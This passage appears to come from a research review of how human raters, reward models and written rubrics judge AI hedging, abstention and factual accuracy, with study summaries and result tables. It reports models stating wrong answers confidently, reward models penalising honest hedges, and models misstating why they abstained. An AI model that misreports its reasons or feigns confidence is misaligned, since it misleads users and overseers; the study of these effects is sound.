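### Raters with search tools, expertise or AI help

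Raters had better conditions in studies from 2025 and 2026. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues generated pairs of long factual replies and inserted errors into one reply of each pair. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of pairs a tie and picked the reply without the inserted errors in 76.8% of the rest. An AI judge built on GPT-4o scored 63% with a simple prompt and 81% once it could search the web. With a more detailed prompt, web search raised its score only from 78% to 80%.

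In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers who could search the web checked 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. In a later round, after more practice, individual accuracy rose to 82.7%. Raters also worked more slowly in that round, averaging about 13 sentences an hour compared with 25 in the first, so extra time may account for some of the gain.

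An AI rater with a search engine was 87.7% accurate, better than either group. It got only 60.5% right on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority verdict. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when they could also see the evidence the AI had found.

Raters' accuracy depended heavily on which parts of the AI's work they saw. Seeing its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower their accuracy on those it had judged wrongly. When the display also included the AI's reasoning and verdict, raters tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. In the later round, the search results and quotations no longer helped the more practised raters, and a full display with the AI's verdict and confidence made them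 less accurate.

The raters in this study could also abstain, by choosing "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers asked them to avoid that option and counted it as an error. The raters were therefore graded in the same right-or-wrong way that rewards models for guessing.

Expertise may not be enough to spot errors when the material is difficult. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists who had published in their fields. Each specialist proposed research questions, an AI system wrote reports on them, and the specialist checked sentences from the reports they felt most confident about. These sentences included 143 hidden test sentences with known labels, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists labelled 60.8% of the test sentences correctly.

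Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%, though the specialists could not have known that. The specialists made 56 mistakes, of which at most 23 were sound sentences wrongly rejected, so they accepted at least 33 planted errors. Their false-positive rate was therefore between 28% and 47%, which overlaps with the rates for hurried non-specialists judging the untrained models in the RLHF experiment. But the specialists' material was much harder, since one sentence may rest on several scientific papers.

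The same specialists then reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and reasons, and decided whether to change their own verdicts. Over three rounds with progressively stronger checkers, the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first round, they accepted the AI's correction in 80% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. Where they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own verdict 83% of the time.

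The specialists seem to have done better than the crowdworkers, who tended to follow wrong verdicts. One likely reason, besides expertise, is that the specialists committed to a judgment before they saw the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI advice.

The following table sets the main results side by side. The tasks differ too much for a ranking of the raters across studies.

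| Study | Who judged, and with what help | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Non-experts choosing between two long replies, ties excluded | 76.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | Crowdworkers with web search | 75.1%, later 82.7% |
| Jain and colleagues | AI rater with web search | 87.7% |
| Jain and colleagues | AI rater, with people judging its uncertain cases from its evidence | 91.3% |
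| Huang and colleagues | Specialists alone | 60.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Specialists reviewing AI verdicts | 90.9% |

The findings have changed since 2023 for raters with search tools, time and well-designed AI help. But overall accuracy is not enough to work out the abstention threshold a model would face. If 80% of the sentences in a set are true, a rater who accepts everything is 80% accurate but has a false-positive rate of 100%. Studies of factual checking would be more useful here if they always reported false positives and false negatives separately.

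Good checking also takes a lot of time and money. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours for 944 sentences, or about 25 minutes each. For ordinary chatbot answers, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) puts the cost of checking a claim from scratch at about $7.50. Two more annotators then labelled 50 of its claims after being given the relevant passage, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. Finding the evidence seems to be most of the work, and it is also the step where AI help did the least harm.

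All of this helps a developer who wants to score answers by whether they are right. It doesn't help a rater judge an "I don't know", because the rater would have to estimate what the model knows.

### Judging a model's knowledge from how it writes

People are poor at judging what a model knows even when it gives an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The questions came from academic multiple-choice tests and trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer, and chose questions that covered the whole range of confidence.

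In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. So the models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about what they knew, but readers got very little of it from the explanations.

Participants had little besides the model's reply to rely on. In the trivia experiment, the researchers told them not to look up the answers, and most lacked the expertise for the academic questions. When they answered those questions themselves after reading the model's reply, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

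In another experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and whether they were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They tried all the wordings on each question, so the wording carried no information about what the model knew. People still trusted an answer less when the explanation was worded as not sure. They also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

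The researchers then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's confidence followed accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges that match the model's confidence can therefore help readers judge its answers, but readers cannot tell which hedges match. If a model had only learned to hedge more, people would trust both its right and wrong answers less.

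### Judging it from other answers and from difficulty

A rater who sees many replies from one model might learn where its knowledge ends. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such inferences. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks.

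For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers had to search for pairs that would change someone's mind. People appeared more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), according to a statistical model fitted to the data.

When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. In one case, a Llama 2 model worked out who was playing where after several football players swapped positions. Participants then expected it to solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

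To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues used the statistical model to predict what people would believe about each, and scored the predictions against the models' actual answers. The score for a single question was

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the predicted belief that it would answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers rescaled the average so that its maximum is 1. A user with weight α should rely on the model only when *b* exceeds α/(1 + α). This is the user's version of the abstention threshold, and it depends on α in the same way that Kalai and colleagues' threshold depends on their penalty.

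At a threshold of 50%, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569, but at 99% they fitted it worst, with a score of 0.379. The researchers conclude that where mistakes are costly, people become overconfident about the most capable models after seeing a little of their work.

That conclusion rests on a narrow gap, since the best score at 99% was 0.392, for the small model Alpaca. It also rests on predicted beliefs, which the researchers did not measure separately for each model. A safer conclusion is that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of success on questions it went on to fail. Nearly all the weight at 99% falls on questions the model got wrong, so scores near 0.38 or 0.39 correspond to that level of confidence.

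A rater with no other answers to compare can still consider whether the question seems hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested how well that works. They gave GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They also asked people how likely a person would be to fail each item, and used the replies to put all five tasks on one difficulty scale.

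Models failed more often on items that people found hard, so difficulty would give a rater some real information about whether an answer was wrong. But there was hardly any level of difficulty at which the models were reliable. They could solve very hard items and still fail simple ones, and GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mostly on items of medium or high difficulty. The paper gives the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeds when the sum is written as "3913 + 92 =".

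Abstention tracked difficulty even less closely than correctness did. Harder questions drew more wrong answers, but mostly not more replies that avoided the question. Newer GPT models avoided questions less often than older ones, and GPT-4 almost never did, but wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance.

This fall in avoidance overstates how much honest abstention disappeared. Zhou and colleagues counted any reply that failed to answer as avoidance, including irrelevant text and refusals on ethical grounds. The early models often produced text that didn't answer the question. In the models trained to follow instructions, more of the remaining avoidance was admitting ignorance, though not consistently.

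The researchers also asked people to mark the models' outputs as correct, avoidant or incorrect, with an option for "unsure". Participants often accepted wrong answers at almost every level of difficulty, except on easy additions and a wide range of anagrams, which are simple to check. They could tell when an item was hard but still accepted too many of the answers to it. Most of them were not experts, so specialists might have done better on the science questions.

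Some newer models abstain often, while others almost never do. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained in 0.2% of replies. The Gemini models abstained in about 6%, the Claude models in 36–49% and ChatGPT Astra in 63%.

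The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Every model abstained somewhat more often, but the change was statistically significant for only two models after correction for multiple comparisons. How often a model abstained therefore depended more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. An "I don't know" from a model that almost never gives that answer is quite different evidence from an "I don't know" from a model that gives it more than half the time. A rater who doesn't know which model wrote the reply can't take this into account.

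### No test of the judgment itself

None of these studies asked people to judge from an "I don't know" whether the model could have answered, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Zhou and colleagues asked people only to recognise avoidance, and Hosking and colleagues defined refusing a reasonable request as an error. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did estimate what a model knew, but they always had an answer in front of them.

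Nahar and colleagues came closest, since their participants evaluated abstentions one at a time. But the researchers had instructed the models to abstain and asked participants how satisfying each abstention was, so the ratings could not be right or wrong about what the models knew.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could use a knowledge probe to find questions that a model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong, collect its abstentions on both, and ask raters to estimate the chance that it would have answered correctly. Existing results suggest that raters would do poorly. People barely beat chance when they could read an answer and an explanation, and with an abstention they would have little to judge by except the difficulty of the question.

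A model that abstains may still know the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on questions with two possible answers, offering "Unknown" as a third choice. The researchers took the questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" only because it was offered, and asked them again without that choice. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew the answers to about a third of these questions.

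The researchers also asked the models whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the question had no answer. The models gave the second reason in 94.6–100% of cases. A rater who accepted that reason would have approved nearly all of these abstentions, including those on questions the models could answer.

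## Audits of preference data and reward models

Nobody has tested whether raters can judge a lone "I don't know", but researchers can examine what models have learned from raters' choices. Preference datasets record which replies raters chose, and a reward model can score any reply a researcher writes. The developers of one early model suspected that their raters had rewarded hedging too much, while later audits found reward models that penalized it.

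### An instruction to reward humility

Ouyang and colleagues told the people who ranked InstructGPT's replies to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. The finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions. For example, it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode, but the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately because it depended on factors such as the cannonball's weight and what the pumpkin was made of. It then listed some likely outcomes, the last of which was "completely obliterating" the pumpkin.

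The right answer was on the model's list, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the hedge. GPT-3, without this training, answered without hedging that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the cannonball would bounce off. A rater comparing the two replies would have been right to choose the hedged one. If many comparisons were like this, a reward model could learn to reward hedging for its own sake.

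Ouyang and colleagues similarly suspected that labelers following the humility instruction may have favored replies that hedged, and that the reward model picked this up. They did not test this, which would have required a second model trained on rankings collected without the instruction. They chose the pumpkin question to illustrate the problem and did not measure how often the model over-hedged.

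Another of the paper's examples suggests that the hedging was partly a matter of style. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, offered several invented theories that it attributed to experts, and added that no hard evidence supported them. A model that tracked its own knowledge would have answered the pumpkin question plainly and rejected the premise of the sock question.

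The labelers' other instructions may have contributed. Ouyang and colleagues generally told them to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. If labelers did so, they applied the humility instruction mostly to questions they understood well, where hedging is less likely to help.

### An audit that found a penalty for hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of overconfidence in language models, first by comparing models at different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on demonstrations used more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", while the RLHF version did the reverse.

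They then tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open-source chatbot. They gave it questions about capital cities paired with phrases such as "I think it's" and compared its scores for different phrasings. They also counted hedges and emphatic phrases in four preference datasets used to train that reward model.

| Wording | Average reward score | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
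|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | not reported | not reported |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The reward model scores plain wording 5.89 higher than hedged wording, which under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the plain wording.

The gap in the datasets is far smaller. Assuming they contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, raters chose texts with a hedge about 47% of the time and texts with an emphatic phrase about 48% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they ignored wording. When the researchers compared texts in pairs, raters picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The researchers concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but do not favor certainty.

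The reward model therefore seems to have turned the raters' slight tendency into a strong one. The length of the test replies may explain part of this, because a hedge makes up most of a very short reply about a capital city but could be one word among hundreds in a training example. A developer who checked only the raters' choices would have had little warning of how the reward model would score short, hedged replies.

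Even the slight tendency to reject hedged replies may not reflect a dislike of hedging. The comparison does not control for correctness, and hedged replies may have been wrong more often. In another part of the same study, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models and found that 53% of emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones. If replies in the preference datasets followed the same pattern, raters who cared only about accuracy would have rejected more of the hedged ones.

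The humility instruction and this audit do not contradict each other, because different raters worked from different instructions. Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave assertive replies higher scores, which fits the audit, but in both cases it is unclear how much of the effect is due to quality.

The reward model's preference for plain statements matters because people read them as confident. In a trivia game about capital cities, participants decided from the opening words of a reply whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on the reply about 90% of the time when it opened plainly or emphatically, and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it opened with a hedge. A model that drops its hedges can therefore lead people to trust its wrong answers, even if it never adds "I'm certain."

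Another version of the game scored participants' decisions and gave them feedback after each round. In the first 20 rounds, some participants saw five emphatic wrong answers, and others saw five hedged right ones. In the remaining rounds, when the wording matched correctness again, the first group decided correctly 86% of the time and the second 98%. Each group had only 25 participants, but the result suggests that users recover more easily from excessive hedging than from overconfidence.

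### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

A cleaner test gives a reward model the same answer twice with different levels of confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using replies from RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected replies for testing reward models. They added an instruction that replies should include a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) score to each reply.

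The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, whether people had preferred or rejected the reply. When the researchers gave the rejected reply high confidence and the preferred reply low confidence, the models chose the rejected one much more often than before. The comparison between copies is better evidence of bias than the dataset counts, because the copies differed only in their confidence scores and quality cannot explain the preference. But the experiments tested numerical scores, not hedged wording or abstention. Leng and colleagues also note that preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the reward models had little chance to learn what they should mean.

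They tried two remedies. One gave the reward model further training to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores during reinforcement learning:

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here *r₀* is the reward for the reply with its confidence score removed, *m* is a running average of recent rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher stated confidence raises the reward for a reply that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below.

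The following results are for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answering TruthfulQA questions without reasoning first. Lower calibration error is better, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.461 | 0.551 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.425 | 0.544 | 46.5% |
| RLHF with the retrained reward model | 0.399 | 0.581 | 47.0% |
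| RLHF with adjusted scores | 0.349 | 0.486 | 44.6% |

The adjusted scores produced the best calibration and the worst discrimination. The model's stated confidence came closer to its average accuracy, but no longer helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the same method cut calibration error from 0.173 to 0.046, while discrimination barely changed (0.582 to 0.584). Both results are consistent with a model that had learned to sound less confident overall. The retrained reward model improved both measures on TruthfulQA, but lowered discrimination to 0.557 on CommonsenseQA.

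The table also complicates the claim that RLHF makes calibration worse. For this model without reasoning, ordinary RLHF reduced calibration error on four of the six datasets, and accuracy rose on the same four. A model that always states high confidence becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right, even if it is no better at telling which of its answers are right.

Neither remedy needs an answer key, so both are easy to use. But they tie confidence to whether people liked a reply or the reward model scored it highly. If raters accept a persuasive wrong answer, both methods train the language model to be confident about it.

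### How a reward model should rank hedged answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, varied correctness and hedging separately. They took questions with known answers and wrote each answer in two ways, either directly ("The answer is ...") or after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that an unbiased reward model that is capable at the task should produce this order:

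right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

They tested five reward models on four benchmarks covering mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning. Three were close to the best available, and a fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, was of the same generation. The fifth was the older OpenAssistant model from the 2024 audit.

The models departed furthest from this order on wrong answers, where hedging should earn a higher score. With the four newer models, the hedged version scored higher between 0.7% and 28.3% of the time on every benchmark, except with the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where it scored higher 62.6% of the time.

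Adding the hedge to the right answer also lowered its win rate against a direct wrong answer, by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest drop, 9.4 points, although it had penalized hedges heavily in the 2024 audit. This may be because it was already poor at picking right answers without the hedge, so it had less accuracy to lose.

These results matter for training because they determine whether hedging can ever pay. Let *a* be the extra reward for stating a right answer directly instead of hedging it, and *b* the extra reward for hedging a wrong answer instead of stating it directly. If the model's chance of being right is *p* and both margins are positive, a direct answer earns more on average when

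p > b / (a + b)

This is the abstention threshold applied to hedging. If *a* is positive and *b* is negative, the direct answer gets a higher reward whatever *p* is. The win rates suggest that *b* was negative for most of these reward models. A model trained on such rewards would score higher by dropping every hedge, even on answers it assigned almost no chance of being correct.

### What the correction changes

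Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged the activity for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction representing hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity for every new reply:

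h′ = h − (v · h)v

where *h* is the original activity and *v* is the hedging direction, scaled to length 1. The model computes its score from *h′*.

The next table shows the effect on Skywork-Llama-8B for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer: hedged beats direct | 2.4% | 47.1% |
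| Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| Right answer: direct beats hedged, when the reward model ranks the answers correctly | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| Right answer: direct beats hedged, when the reward model ranks them incorrectly | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Before the correction, the reward model almost always scored the direct version higher. Afterwards, a hedged right answer usually scored higher than a direct wrong one, though the hedged version of a wrong answer still scored higher slightly less than half the time. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after, so the correction did not damage their general ability to rank replies.

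The last two rows, which both concern right answers, show that the corrected scores follow the reward model's own uncertainty. The reward model favors the direct version when it correctly identifies the answer as right, and the hedged version when it mistakes a different answer for the right one. It has no information about whether the model that wrote the reply was sure.

A reward model that can't identify the right television station may score hedging above a direct answer, even for a model that names the station correctly nine times in ten and so has good reason to be confident. A model that is right one time in twenty would get the same reward for the same hedge. The correction makes hedging depend on what is hard for the reward model, much as a human rater's score for an abstention may depend on what is hard for the rater.

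The problem is smaller when the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, because the trained model's chance of being right then affects how often its answers earn the higher rewards. Even then, win rates don't measure the margins *a* and *b*, so they can't establish how sure a model would have to be for a direct answer to earn more reward on average than "I don't know".

A second experiment found that removing a bias can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. For one model, removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129, while removal at half strength left it almost unchanged. The researchers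 did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so the effect on its hedging is unknown.

### What a written rubric rewards

Many developers now ask an AI judge to score replies using a written rubric, which can state the reward for "I don't know" explicitly instead of leaving a reward model to infer it from choices. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reprints an honesty rubric with a scale from 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, an unconfident wrong one gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. A right answer gets 4 if it is unconfident and 5 if it is confident.

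A judge using the rubric doesn't have to guess what the model knew, which avoids the main difficulty with judging abstentions one at a time. With a top score of 5, the threshold is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one half. The two models in the running example would have the following average scores.

| Chance of being right | Confident answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
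| 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

For answers that are simply right or wrong, hedging never has a higher expected score than both abstaining and answering confidently. Abstaining is best when the model's chance of being right is below 50%, answering confidently is best above 50%, and all three score the same at exactly 50%. A model that maximized its expected score would therefore answer confidently with only a 51% chance of being right. Hedging can be the best choice only when a reply is partly right, because the rubric gives full marks to a reply that makes mistakes but says precisely where it may be wrong.

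Kim and colleagues say that their judging prompts follow the guidelines in *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on training open language models. Their data collection follows the older procedure in *UltraFeedback* (2023), for which Cui, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 score about 256,000 replies from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The rubric has remained in use, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) contains an honesty template with nearly the same wording.

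The threshold of one half holds only if honesty is the whole reward. Kim and colleagues average it with the other three scores, and none of those three rubrics mentions abstention. Suppose, as an illustration, that a judge gives these scores:

| Reply | Instruction-following | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
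| Wrong answer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The threshold drops to 20%. A different judge might score abstentions higher, but the outcome would depend on how it interpreted rubrics that were not written to cover abstention.

The judge also has to know which answers are right. Cui and colleagues planned to assess honesty on datasets with reference answers, which make it easier to check whether a reply's confidence matches its accuracy. The prompt that Kim and colleagues printed contains the question and the replies but no reference answer, so their judge, GPT-5-mini, has to rely on its own knowledge. If it accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, the honesty rubric's threshold would fall from 50% to 33%.

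Turning the scores into preferences creates another problem. For each question, Kim and colleagues collected replies from four models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They labeled the reply with the highest average score as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. If the largest model names the right television station and the smallest replies "I don't know" because it lacks the information, the right answer is preferred and the sensible abstention may be labeled as rejected.

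The smallest model that Kim and colleagues trained had 1.7 billion parameters, and it may not know the station either. If it doesn't, such a pair would teach it to favor an answer it could not have produced over admitting that it doesn't know. Demonstrations from a better-informed trainer cause the same problem. UltraFeedback could produce similar pairs, because it sampled four replies per question from a pool of 17 models chosen to differ in ability. A developer could avoid such pairs by comparing only replies from the model being trained.

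### Guidance that asks for the hidden fact

Some written guidance for judges depends on something they cannot observe. When Cui and colleagues generated their replies, they instructed some models to be "honest about whether it knows the answer" and to express uncertainty explicitly, which is a reasonable request to the model writing the reply. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) gives an AI judge the same sentence as a criterion for choosing between two replies. To apply it literally to an "I don't know", the judge would need to find out whether the model knew the answer.

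AI laboratories can write guidance that doesn't require raters to know what the model knows by ranking outcomes. Kalai and colleagues describe an OpenAI ranking that places a right answer first, abstention second and a wrong answer last. A rater with an answer key can apply this ranking without knowing anything about the model, but would find it harder to do the same with InstructGPT's instruction to reward humility. The honesty rubric uses the same ranking and adds scores that set the confidence threshold for answering at one half, whether the question is about a television station or the dose of a medicine.

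Kim and colleagues caution that the penalty for a wrong answer needs careful calibration in practice. An instruction to be humble leaves each rater to set that penalty.

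## Training on labels made by testing the model itself

A developer who has questions with known answers doesn't need raters to guess what the model knows. The developer can ask the model each question several times and use the number of right answers to decide whether the training example should contain an answer or "I don't know". Someone still has to decide how many right answers count as knowledge, and that threshold strongly affects how cautious the model becomes.

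### The procedure and its sampling error

Most versions follow the same steps. A program takes a question from a collection with reference answers, has the model answer it (often ten times, with some randomness), and compares each answer with the reference. If enough answers are correct, the question counts as known, and the training target is a correct answer. Otherwise the target is a fixed sentence such as "I don't know". The developer then fine-tunes the same model on these pairs of questions and targets, as with human demonstrations.

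In the television example, the model that is right nine times in ten would usually train on the station's name, and the model that is right one time in twenty would usually train on "I don't know". Each demonstration now depends on what the model knows instead of what a trainer knows, which removes the mismatch in Gao's argument.

The label is only an estimate, because it is based on a limited number of answers. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time will get all ten sampled answers wrong with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, draws 256 samples, but a model that is right 1% of the time will still get all of them wrong with probability 0.99^256, or about 0.08. The table below shows how often a question would count as known under four rules, assuming independent answers.

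| Model's chance of being right | Single answer is right | At least 1 of 10 right | All 10 right | At least 1 of 256 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | about 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | about 0% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | about 0% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 99% | almost 100% | 90% | almost 100% |

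When the goal is to teach abstention, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time should not count as known. The model would give 99 wrong answers for every right one, so it should answer only if the abstention threshold is below 1%. There is an 8% chance that all 256 sampled answers are wrong, and the question is then correctly labeled unknown. In the other 92% of cases, at least one answer is right by luck, and the question is wrongly labeled known. Counting a single right answer as knowledge makes more sense when looking for stored facts that further training might bring out.

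Drawing more samples also makes an "at least one" rule more lenient. With ten samples, a question has an even chance of counting as known if the model gets it right 6.7% of the time. With 256 samples, that figure drops to 0.27%. Requiring ten right answers out of ten raises it to 93%. A developer would get about the same threshold by making the penalty for a wrong answer 14 times the reward for a right one.

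A simpler approach is to compare the share of sampled answers that are right with the share below which the model is meant to abstain. More samples then make the label more accurate without changing what it means. If the model is right half the time, the standard error of the measured share is 16 percentage points with ten samples and 3 with 256.

### What the training examples contain

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on one answer per question, the rule that takes the least computation. It kept the reference answer in every training example, then added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. This teaches hedging more than abstention. It also trains the model to produce answers it doesn't know, which Schulman warned against, although those answers are marked "I am unsure".

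The researchers trained models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on MMLU and on ParaRel, a set of factual questions. Their main score, average precision, is high when models give right answers with more confidence than wrong ones. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. For the largest model, the gain was tiny on familiar ParaRel topics (94.4 against 94.0) and large on familiar MMLU subjects (68.9 against 51.9). The paper also reports higher accuracy on the questions the models didn't decline, but that figure doesn't show how many right answers they withheld.

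The trained models also declined 87–99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning data matched to a model's knowledge, uses similar questions to test abstention. They are a weaker test of whether a model tracks its own knowledge, because "I don't know" is a suitable reply to them whatever the model knows.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) measured over-abstention, which is declining to answer questions the model could get right. They took 8,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and drew ten answers to each from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. In their simplest method, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was right, and the model was trained to give one of its own right answers. A second method used the same rule but added a statement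 of confidence before the answer, such as "I'm about 90% confident".

The third method had no cut-off. Each of the ten answers became a separate training example, with "I don't know" in place of the wrong ones. If three of the ten answers were right, the model trained on three right answers and seven abstentions.

In the next table, "errors avoided" is the share of questions the model abstained on after training, among those it failed to answer correctly both before and after. "Over-abstention" is the share it abstained on after training, among those it originally answered correctly.

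| Method | Errors avoided | Over-abstention | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Original model, told it may say it doesn't know | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Known if at least 1 of 10 is right | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Same rule, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One example per sampled answer | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

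The first two trained versions avoided more errors than prompting did and withheld fewer right answers, so they were not just more cautious. The third avoided the most errors but also withheld the most right answers, and its over-abstention rose to 24.4% on a different set of questions.

The third method's extra caution is expected, given its training data. A model that fitted the examples perfectly would say "I don't know" with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is its original chance of being right. The researchers tested it with randomness switched off, so it gave its most likely reply. If its right answers all had the same wording, it would say "I don't know" whenever *p* was below one half. The method's threshold is therefore near 50%, while the simplest method's cut-off for its labels is near 7%.

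Cheng and colleagues labelled the TriviaQA training set of about 87,600 questions using their stricter rule, which counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. By the same rule, 45% of the test questions were labelled known. After fine-tuning, only 6% of the model's replies were wrong answers. It abstained on 84% of the questions labelled unknown, but also on 43% of those labelled known.

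They reduced this over-abstention by turning the labels into preferences. They ranked the model's right answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above its wrong answer for unknown ones. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, raised right answers from 28.6% to 39.3% of replies. Abstentions on unknown questions fell from 46.2% to 38.6% of replies. A rater with an answer key could have ranked the same pairs, but would not have known which questions this model should be taught to abstain on.

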